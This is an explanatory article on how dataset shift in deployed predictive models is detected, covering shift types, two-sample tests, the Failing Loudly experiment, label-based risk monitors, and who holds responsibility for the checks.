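# Checking whether a model's inputs match the conditions it was built for, and who is responsible for the check

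## What it means for inputs to match a model's conditions

A predictive model is a rule that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an estimate of an outcome, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers fit the rule to past cases whose outcomes they know, then measure its accuracy on other past cases. The accuracy figure is therefore specific to the conditions those cases came from, such as a particular hospital, camera, season or group of customers. If someone moves the model or its surroundings change, the figure may no longer hold. The output may not reveal this, because the model still returns a number in the usual format when given an unfamiliar X-ray. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently for this reason.

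Statisticians and engineers have devised many ways to check whether new inputs still match the conditions a model was built for, but a given hospital, car or bank may not use any of them. Both the methods and their use depend on what "match" means, and people use the word in several ways.

### Source, target and three kinds of shift

The source distribution, p(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of input x and outcome y in the data the developer used to train and validate the model. The target distribution, q(x, y), gives the probability of each combination in the data the model receives in use. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that the two distributions are equal. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) calls any difference between them dataset shift.

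Validation can widen the source conditions somewhat. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, which uses data from the same population, from external validation, which uses data on people from another place, period or setting. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The developers used data on 5,909 patients who entered the study between 1999 and 2012, and a later team tested the model on 894 women from 2015 to 2019. A good result in the later group extends the range over which the model's accuracy is known, but only to patients like those 894.

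A joint distribution factors in two ways: p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where p(y | x) is the probability of outcome y given input x. Each of the three standard kinds of shift is a change in a different factor.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. This example is less clear-cut because a reading of 30 corresponds to different weather on each scale, so the relation between input and outcome has arguably changed too.

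Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs (q(y) ≠ p(y)), while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same (q(x | y) = p(x | y)). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on data collected up to August, in which 0.1% of cases are positive. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

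Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the strict definition, the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022), a set of course notes, gives the example of a model that predicts emotions on social media, where a new political climate can change how people react.

Label shift and concept shift are easy to confuse because both change p(y | x). During a pneumonia outbreak, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before. This change follows by Bayes' rule from the new frequency of the disease, so someone who knows that frequency can correct for it, whereas knowing the frequency is not enough to correct for concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the kinds of shift by the direction of causation. On their account, covariate shift can occur in card fraud, where the user's behaviour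 determines the label, and label shift can occur in diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift that required p(y | x) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same. Regulators have their own terms. The FDA, which oversees medical devices in the US, defines "data drift" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives. The glossary lists changing disease trends as one cause, but these would often be label shift in the terms above.

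Researchers have mostly studied covariate shift, but it may not be the most common kind of shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets and found that changes in p(y | x) were the most prevalent. Eight datasets are a small sample, and the result may not apply to images, but it suggests that a check that looks only at inputs could miss the most common kind of shift.

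### A model with two types of input

Suppose half of a model's inputs are type A and half are type B. The model predicts "yes" on every A and "no" on every B. The correct answer is "yes" for 90% of A inputs and 10% of B inputs, so the model is right 90% of the time on each type, and its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%. The table below shows this starting point and one example of each shift.

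| | Share of A | "Yes" rate on A | "Yes" rate on B | "Yes" rate overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% | 90% |
| Label shift | 74% | 97% | 31% | 80% | 90% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 75% |

If A rises to 80% of inputs, comparing old inputs with new ones will show a large change, but accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90%. If A instead stays at 50% of inputs and its "yes" rate falls to 60%, accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75%, even though the inputs look the same as before. This second change can be detected only by checking outcomes, no matter how many inputs are compared.

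The covariate shift is harmless here because the model does equally well on both types. If it had been right on 90% of A and only 60% of B, a move from half B to 80% B would have lowered accuracy from 75% to 66%, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes had not changed. Covariate shift lowers accuracy when it moves inputs towards cases the model handles badly.

In the label-shift row, A makes up 90% of the "yes" cases and 10% of the "no" cases, as in the source, but there are more "yes" cases. Accuracy is unchanged here too. However, a model that reported a 10% probability of "yes" for each B would now be badly wrong, since the true figure is 31%. Someone who sees only the inputs also can't tell label shift from covariate shift. The share of A has risen from 50% to 74%, which fits both label shift with 80% "yes" overall and covariate shift with 69% "yes". This is a simple example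 of the formal limits on judging a model without outcomes.

The target inputs may also include a type C that never appeared in the source data. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that there is then no determinate answer to whether the relation between C and the outcome has changed. The source data give C a probability of zero, so they are compatible with any old "yes" rate for C. The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old and new relations over the inputs, so it becomes arbitrary. Chen and Xia instead pair target inputs with source inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare outcomes within each pair. Their measure is well defined even for C, but it requires outcomes from both populations and a sensible way to measure distance between inputs.

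### The conditions a developer states

So far "conditions" has meant data, but in manuals, contracts and statutes it usually means the use for which the maker offers the product. The European Union's AI Act calls this the "intended purpose". *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines the term to include "the specific context and conditions of use" that the maker sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act defines training data separately.

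A traffic-sign detector that Hodge and colleagues describe shows how the two meanings differ. Its developer built it for cars on the European market. A Chinese road sign is outside the stated conditions (for vehicles, engineers call these the operational design domain). A rare European sign is inside them, but the model may never have learned it if only a few training images include it. The model may also fail to recognize a third sign that is in the training data, because the developer chose training settings that raised the overall score at the expense of that sign.

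An organisation can follow the instructions exactly and still give the model inputs that it cannot handle. A use can also break the instructions while the inputs stay within the source distribution. For example, a developer might train on images from ten countries but license the product for only one, so a driver who crosses into another of the ten would break the stated conditions. Checking a use against the instructions requires having the instructions, while checking inputs against the source distribution requires the training data or a good summary of them, and a buyer may have neither.

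### What a check can find out

People who talk of checking a model's inputs may have any of five questions in mind. The two-type example gives them different answers.

- Has the batch changed? One compares the share of A in last month's inputs with the share in the training data. This takes no outcomes. The answer is yes when A rises to 80%, and no when the "yes" rate on A falls to 60%.
- Is this one input strange? A single A is ordinary whatever the share of A may be, while a single C is not. The batch comparison of Rabanser and colleagues cannot decide, as they point out, whether any given input is out of distribution.
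- Has accuracy fallen? Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat this as a separate test from the first question, with a tolerance chosen beforehand. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the concept shift in the table is a harmful shift. A direct answer requires outcomes, which in clinics often arrive late, cost a lot or never come.
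- Does the learned relation still hold? Accuracy is a poor guide to this. If the "yes" rate fell from 90% to 85% on A and from 10% to 5% on B, the relation would have changed for every input, and accuracy would still be 90%.
- Can the wanted quantity be computed for the new population at all? Take a town where 80% of inputs are of type A. If the old rates carry over, the overall "yes" rate there is 74%, and nobody has to collect a single outcome to know it. If some of the town's inputs are of type C, no quantity of data on A and B will supply the answer without a further assumption that ties C to the other two.

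### False alarms, missed detections and AUROC

Most checks compute a number from the data and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A false alarm (Type I error) occurs when the check raises an alarm but the change it tests for has not happened. A missed detection (Type II error) occurs when the change has happened and the check raises no alarm. The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that has happened, which equals one minus the probability of a missed detection.

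Designers usually fix the rate of false alarms first, often at 5%. A test with that setting, run every week on fresh data when nothing has changed, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. If the true share of A rises from 50% to 60%, a test on 100 inputs will detect the change about half the time, and a test on 1,000 inputs almost always will. With 100,000 inputs, the test will reliably detect a rise from 50% to 51%, which in the example makes no difference to accuracy. That alarm is correct if the test is meant to detect any change in the batch, but false if it is meant to detect a fall in accuracy. Much of the disagreement over whether a monitor works arises because users want it to detect different things.

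AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, without requiring a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues explain it as the chance that a random case with the condition gets a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the later group of women. AUROC can also be used to evaluate a detector of strange inputs, with the strange inputs as the positive cases.

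A score can have a high AUROC and still be unusable without adjustment. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Setting that threshold requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Doctors who operate at a 10% estimated risk of malignancy accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each necessary one. Someone must make a similar judgement when setting an alarm on a model's inputs, weighing investigations that find nothing against failures that nobody investigates.

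### Who might do the checking

Four parties could check whether a model's inputs match the conditions it was built for. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds or sells the model and normally holds the training data, but may never see the inputs that arrive after the sale. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, such as a hospital or bank. It has the inputs and sometimes the outcomes, but often not the training data. An individual user, such as a driver or someone typing to a chatbot, sees one case at a time and can hardly judge a distribution from it. The European Commission's text excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer. A regulator usually has neither the training data nor the inputs, but it can require others to collect evidence and hand it over. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities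 have this role.

Inside a company, the work divides further. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists model developers, data engineers, domain experts, deployment teams, outside model suppliers and end users among those who may share responsibility for a failure. It also describes how staff lose trust in a monitor that often raises alarms that lead to nothing, and how some teams ignore it or switch it off.

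In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. They found that software now does much of the observing, detecting and reporting, but people still do most of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them. A good detector therefore achieves little unless someone is clearly responsible for acting on its alarms. There is also little evidence that monitors work in practice. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

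## Comparing new data with training data: the 2019 Failing Loudly experiment

The most direct way to find out whether a model's inputs have changed is to compare a batch of new inputs with the training data. Statisticians have had good tests for single-number inputs, such as a patient's age, since the 1930s. But an image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there was no agreed best practice for such data. *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 conference paper by Rabanser and colleagues, therefore compared the main options. Researchers still use the experiment as a benchmark.

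"Failing Loudly" assumes that the person checking has old (source) inputs with known outcomes and new (target) inputs without them. The null hypothesis is that the old and new inputs have the same distribution, written p(x) = q(x). Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value below 0.05 triggers an alarm.

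### Reducing each image to a few numbers

Failing Loudly used two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 grey values. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each with 3,072 values. One can test all these values directly, but the paper also tried several ways of reducing each image to fewer values first.

Principal components analysis finds the directions along which the training images vary most and records each image's position along the first 32. For CIFAR-10, these 32 numbers capture roughly 80% of the variance. Sparse random projection takes less computation. It computes 32 weighted sums of the pixels, using random weights that are mostly zero. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image to a short code, here 32 numbers, and tries to rebuild the image from it. "Failing Loudly" tests both a trained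 autoencoder and one whose weights were left random.

*Failing Loudly* also used the outputs of an image classifier trained on the source data. The classifier's last step, the softmax, gives a probability for each category, so an MNIST image becomes ten numbers that add up to one. A cruder version keeps only the most probable category.

### The tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number at a time. Let F_p(z) be the share of old inputs with a value of z or less, and F_q(z) the same share for new inputs. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

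Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 30% of the old images and 42% of the new ones have a brightness of 100 or less, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, then Z = 0.12.

An image reduced to 32 numbers needs 32 KS tests. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate and they were independent, at least one would give a false alarm 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the overall false-alarm rate and K is the number of tests. With α at 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.0016 for 32 numbers and about 0.00006 for the 784 raw pixels of MNIST, so a change in any one pixel must be very clear to raise an alarm.

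Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers together. It starts from a measure of similarity between two inputs, κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The authors set σ to the median distance between inputs. With m old inputs x and n new inputs x′, the estimate is:

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

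The first two sums run over pairs of different inputs within a batch, and the last over pairs with one input from each. MMD² is the average similarity within the old batch, plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between them. In the earlier example with types A and B, suppose two inputs have similarity 1 if they are the same type and 0 otherwise. If the share of A rises from 50% to 80%, the three averages in large batches are 0.50, 0.68 and 0.50, so MMD² = 0.50 + 0.68 − 1.00 = 0.18. With no change, it would be zero. To get a p-value, one shuffles the old and new inputs together many times, recomputes MMD² each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original value. Because the method compares every pair, Failing Loudly ran it on at most 1,000 new images.

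Failing Loudly used a chi-squared test for the single predicted category. The test compares the number of images in each category with the number expected if both batches had the same proportions.

Another approach is to train a second classifier to tell old data from new. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two batches have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

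They also derive the test's approximate power, where n is now the number of held-out inputs, ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus ½, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would detect the change 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out inputs, but only 26% with 100. Inputs used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test it, so using more of them for training improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test. For this reason, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that the method is unsuitable for small datasets.

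### What the experiment found

Failing Loudly altered the test set by adding random noise to images, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, and by removing some or all of the images of one category. It also used adversarial images, which contain small, calculated changes that mislead a classifier, and combined some of these shifts. Noise and image transformations came in three strengths, and most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The number of new images ranged from 10 to 10,000, and the paper repeated everything on five random splits of the data.

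The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected, averaged over both collections.

| Reduction | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
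| Trained autoencoder | KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Softmax outputs | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted category | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| None (raw pixels) | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. Failing Loudly calls it surprising that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. The old-versus-new classifier did poorly with 100 images or fewer, which is consistent with the power formula, but caught up with larger samples.

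Even the best method missed a fifth of the shifts with 10,000 images, but this average covers very different cases. With 1,000 images, it detected 97% of the strongest image transformations but only 10% of the weakest noise shifts, and using 10,000 images did not improve detection of the noise. With 100 images, it detected 64% of shifts when all the images were affected and 25% when a tenth were. Failing Loudly suggests that a detector of individual strange inputs may work better when few images are affected. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor would work in a particular hospital or company, where the mix of shifts would be different.

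### Why the classifier's own outputs work well

There is a theoretical reason to test a classifier's outputs if the change is a label shift. Lipton and colleagues call the method black box shift detection, because it needs only the model's predictions and not its inner workings. Write ŷ for the prediction. Under label shift, the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. Hence:

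q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y), summing over the outcomes y

The model in the two-type example predicts "yes" for 90% of true "yes" cases and 10% of true "no" cases. If true "yes" cases rise from 50% to 80%, its "yes" predictions rise from 50% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Someone who knows the model's 90% and 10% rates can use the 74% to calculate the new share of true "yes" cases: (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 80%.

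Lipton and colleagues prove the general result that, under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of outcomes does. The proof requires that every outcome in the target data also occurs in the source data, and that the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each prediction for each true outcome) is invertible. A model that predicted "yes" equally often for both groups would fail the second condition, because the distribution of its predictions would stay the same when the outcomes shifted. The model doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased, although a better one gives a more powerful test. In a trial on MNIST, they removed half of the images of the digit 5 from one batch. A test on the model's predictions detected this more often than a kernel test, related to MMD, on the images themselves.

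The theorem guarantees that a label shift changes the distribution of predictions, but the change may be too small to detect. In the Failing Loudly experiment, KS tests on softmax outputs detected only 40% of the missing-category shifts with 1,000 images. Removing a tenth of the zeros lowers their share of MNIST from about 10% to 9%, and 1,000 images are too few to detect that difference reliably.

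Most of the simulated shifts were not label shifts, so the theorem does not explain why softmax outputs did best overall. Having fewer numbers to test helps, because the Bonferroni cut-off is then less strict (0.005 for ten numbers). But principal components also reduce the image to fewer numbers, and they did no better than raw pixels. Training probably matters more, because it makes the outputs sensitive to the features that distinguish the categories. Adversarial changes to an image, for example, hardly alter the pixels but change the output a lot. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* and found that KS tests on raw CIFAR-10 pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts with 1,000 images. In the original experiment, tests on softmax outputs detected 83% of the adversarial shifts, averaged over both collections.

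Softmax outputs also include the model's confidence. Noise may lower the probability of a "7" from 99% to 70% without changing the prediction, and a test on the predicted category alone would not detect the change. A company that already runs a classifier can build such a detector with little extra work.

### How a reduction can hide a shift

Any reduction gives some different inputs the same short description, so the inputs can shift without changing the descriptions. Suppose inputs of a new type, C, replace half of the A inputs, and the model predicts "yes" for both types. It still predicts "yes" half the time, so a test on its predictions detects no shift, even though a quarter of the inputs are now of a type that the developer never tested.

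Lipton and colleagues state the limit formally. If the inputs have the same distribution, so do the predictions, but the reverse is not generally true. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of predictions does not. They speculate that such cases are very unlikely to arise by accident, and do not offer their method as a defence against a deliberate attacker. Their experiment gives some support to this speculation, but only for the kinds of shift they simulated.

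### Too much data and too little

Large batches cause the opposite problem, where a test flags changes too small to affect accuracy, as in the earlier example of a rise from 50% to 51%. For n old and m new values, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when Z exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). This threshold is about 0.061 with 1,000 values in each batch and about 0.006 with 100,000.

Suppose a hospital's share of patients under 40 rises from 30% to 31%, and the share under any other age changes by no more than that. Then Z = 0.01, which is far below the threshold for the smaller batches but above it for the larger ones.

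*Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025) calls this the "vanishing p-value problem" and concludes that it makes hypothesis tests worthless for many large datasets. That goes too far, because the test correctly detects that the distribution has changed. The mistake is to treat a small p-value as a sign of a large change. The statistic Z does measure the size of the change, and an organisation could decide in advance what size would matter, but the test doesn't provide that threshold.

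Rabanser and colleagues found a real example by accident. Their tests detected a difference between MNIST's training and test images, which researchers had assumed were split at random. Many of the most unusual images were of the digit 6. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected cut-off of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to the classifier.

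With too little data, the lack of an alarm is equally hard to interpret. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a test that, with the same number of inputs, has about a 20% chance of detecting a small change and a nearly 100% chance of detecting a large one. If this test raises no alarm, a large change is unlikely, but there may well be a small one. The paper recommends choosing the smallest change that would matter and then calculating how many inputs it takes to detect it. Sometimes no number of new inputs is enough. With only 1,000 training values, the KS threshold stays above 0.043 however large the new batch is, because the training distribution is itself uncertain.

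### Why engineers distrust the alarms

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, found that the problem engineers mentioned most was alerts raised while a model was performing adequately. Many teams had put an alert on every input and output column. One engineer described people "getting bombed" with alerts, and another said colleagues dreaded their turn on call. One company was building a model to filter out the unnecessary alerts.

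Large companies also struggle with the comparison itself. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) note that the historical data may be too large to compare with, or unavailable for privacy reasons. A common solution is to keep a rolling sample of past data and test each column against it, but they cite several earlier works that found this produces too many false alarms. At Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, judged statistical tests too sensitive and too uninformative for the amount of data in their pipelines, and looked for other ways to measure change.

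Most of the work remains even after a correct alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) describes a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a monitor raises an alarm. The cause could be a harmless temporary dip, a real change in the market or a bug in the company's own data, and the engineer can't tell which from the alarm. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 31 of the 94 sources reported difficulty tracing a fault to its cause, the most commonly reported problem.

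### Judging whether a shift is harmful

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to find out whether a detected shift matters, using the same classifier that tells old data from new. The tester asks an expert for the correct answers to the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measures the original model's accuracy on them. If accuracy is much lower than on the old data, the shift is probably harmful.

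This method needs examples labelled with their outcomes. *Failing Loudly* found that their number could be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the whole sample, so 10 to 100 might be enough for 10,000 inputs. In one test, the source data were photographs of objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, and the target data showed the same objects from the other side. The two-sample tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

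The heuristic is better at identifying a harmful shift than at measuring the harm. In the earlier example, the model is right on only 60% of B inputs, and its overall accuracy falls from 75% to 66% as B becomes more common. The inputs that look most typical of the new data are all of type B, so the expert would find an accuracy of 60% and overestimate the damage. The heuristic also fails if the relation between input and outcome changes while the inputs stay the same. The old-versus-new classifier can then do no better than chance, so there is no alarm and nobody asks the expert. Later methods that monitor error assess harm more directly.

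### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

Pullu and colleagues repeated three of the methods and broadly confirmed the original figures. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average. They then tried the methods on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. This table had no real outcomes, so they constructed an outcome column and changed part of it at known points. The tests compared inputs and outcomes together, so the results do not show how well a monitor would do with inputs alone.

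KS tests raised an alarm on every batch, whether or not it contained a change, and MMD did so on almost every batch. The size of the table is unlikely to be the cause, because these tests used samples of at most 20,000 rows. The paper traces the KS failure to two columns of identification numbers. The old and new samples came from different parts of the table, so they contained different identifiers, which produced a gap of about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the deliberately introduced change. The paper does not test whether removing those columns or sampling more evenly would solve the problem.

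A faster approximation of MMD did much better. It averages randomly chosen functions of each row instead of comparing every pair, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than its square. When the authors changed between 5% and 10% of outcomes, it detected 80% of the affected batches and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. When they changed less than 0.6%, it detected none. The false-alarm rate is somewhat understated, because the authors measured it partly on unaffected batches they had also used to set the threshold.

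They also showed that testing columns separately can miss a change in how the columns relate to each other. For example, two yes-or-no columns could always agree in the old data and always disagree in the new, while each is half "yes" in both datasets. Separate KS tests would find no change. In artificial data where only the relation between inputs and outcome changed, separate KS tests missed every change in two of the five families of data, while MMD detected them all.

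Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on unchanged census data. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, but on fewer than two days with batches of 200. KS tests raised false alarms on an average of 0.4 days or fewer. They also detected a large change in age on up to 90% of days. MMD with default settings detected almost nothing.

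The KS result looks too good, because even a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate should give 1.5 alarm days in 30 on average, and uncorrected tests on 14 columns should give many more. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables list identical counts with and without it. The finding about small batches is clear, but the other rates are a poor guide to what a company should expect.

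Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, calculate how much each feature of an input contributed to the model's prediction, then test whether the distribution of these contributions has changed. They report that this test is more sensitive to changes in model behaviour than the usual comparisons of inputs or predictions. However, the contributions depend only on the input and the model, so they too stay the same if only the relation between input and outcome changes.

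For text, the usual first step is to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The same tests can then compare two batches of embeddings. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared human-written and machine-written texts this way, using a test based on each text's nearest neighbours. The test missed fewer differences as the samples grew, but the original version's false alarm rate could be above or below the intended 5%. A recalibrated version stayed close to 5% and kept most of its ability to detect differences.

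The choice of test can matter a great deal when there are few texts. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compared news articles from different categories. With 100 articles in each batch, its new test detected the difference about 80% of the time, while the competing tests averaged about 25%. A human reader can easily tell sports news from business news, so a monitor that uses one of the weaker tests could miss an obvious change in what people are writing to a model.

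## Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones: monitors built from 2021 to 2026

A two-sample test can detect that inputs have changed, but whoever receives the alarm usually wants to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. Since 2021, researchers have built monitors that address this question more directly. They differ mainly in how many labels (true outcomes for new inputs) they need, and those that need few or none must compensate with other information or with assumptions about what has changed.

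### Why unlabelled inputs do not determine accuracy

Suppose someone knows the source distribution p(x, y) exactly and has enough new inputs to know q(x), the target distribution of inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that, without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target data is identifiable from this information if and only if it leaves just one possible q(y | x), the relation between input and outcome in the target data.

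The argument is short. Suppose two different relations, q₁ and q₂, both fit everything the person knows. The accuracy of a classifier f under q₁ differs from its accuracy under q₂ by:

Σ q(x) [q₁(f(x) | x) − q₂(f(x) | x)], summing over the inputs x

Suppose that, for each input, f predicts the outcome whose probability under q₁ exceeds its probability under q₂ by the most. Then no term in the sum is negative, and every term where the relations differ is positive, so f's accuracy differs between q₁ and q₂ even though the unlabelled data are the same. Any method that uses only those data must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The concept shift in the two-type example was such a case.

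Assuming a particular kind of shift can make the model's accuracy on the target data identifiable. Under covariate shift, q(y | x) equals p(y | x), so one can estimate this accuracy by weighting each labelled source case by q(x)/p(x), provided every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. Under label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y), which one can estimate from the model's predictions.

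The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about accuracy. The version of the two-type model that is right on 90% of A and 60% of B has an accuracy of 75% when the share of A is 50%. If that share rises to 60%, accuracy rises to 78% under covariate shift but falls to 72% under label shift. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this with two overlapping bell curves and conclude that no single method can work for every kind of shift.

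Average thresholded confidence is a practical method for estimating a model's error rate on new inputs. If a model is wrong on 10% of its validation data, the method finds the confidence level that 10% of validation inputs fall below. If 25% of new inputs fall below the same level, it estimates an error rate of 25%. For newly collected versions of the ImageNet photo collection, the best variant was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. The method did worst when the categories contained kinds of object that were absent from training, with an average error of 18 points on one dataset, and such unfamiliar inputs are a main reason to monitor a model.

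### Tracking the error with true labels

If labels do arrive, even late, the monitor can measure mistakes directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a monitor of this kind that later work uses as a baseline. Its central quantity is the risk, or expected loss. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the risk is the error rate. Because the target distribution may keep changing, the monitor follows the running risk, which is the average over all t cases so far:

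R̄ₜ = (1/t) Σ E[loss on case i], summing over i = 1, …, t

Before deployment, the user chooses a tolerance ε and computes U, an upper confidence bound on the source risk, from held-out labelled data. After each new label, the monitor computes Lₜ, a lower confidence bound on the running risk, and raises an alarm if:

Lₜ > U + ε

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Recomputing it after every case creates many chances for error, so the monitor uses a time-uniform bound, which has at least a 95% chance of being correct at every moment simultaneously. If U fails with probability at most δ_S and the sequence of lower bounds ever fails with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds however long the monitor runs and however the distribution changes, provided the cases are independent, the loss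 is bounded, and the labelled cases are representative. If a hospital learns the outcome only for patients who return, the monitor tracks the error only on those patients.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on corrupted MNIST digits, with a network trained on clean ones and a tolerance of ten percentage points. Clean images raised no alarm. The only consistently harmful corruption was moving the digit within the frame, which looks like the mildest change to a human eye. They also tested the monitor on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, using a model that outputs a set of candidate labels. The share of sets that missed the right label consistently exceeded the tolerance only in the thickest fog.

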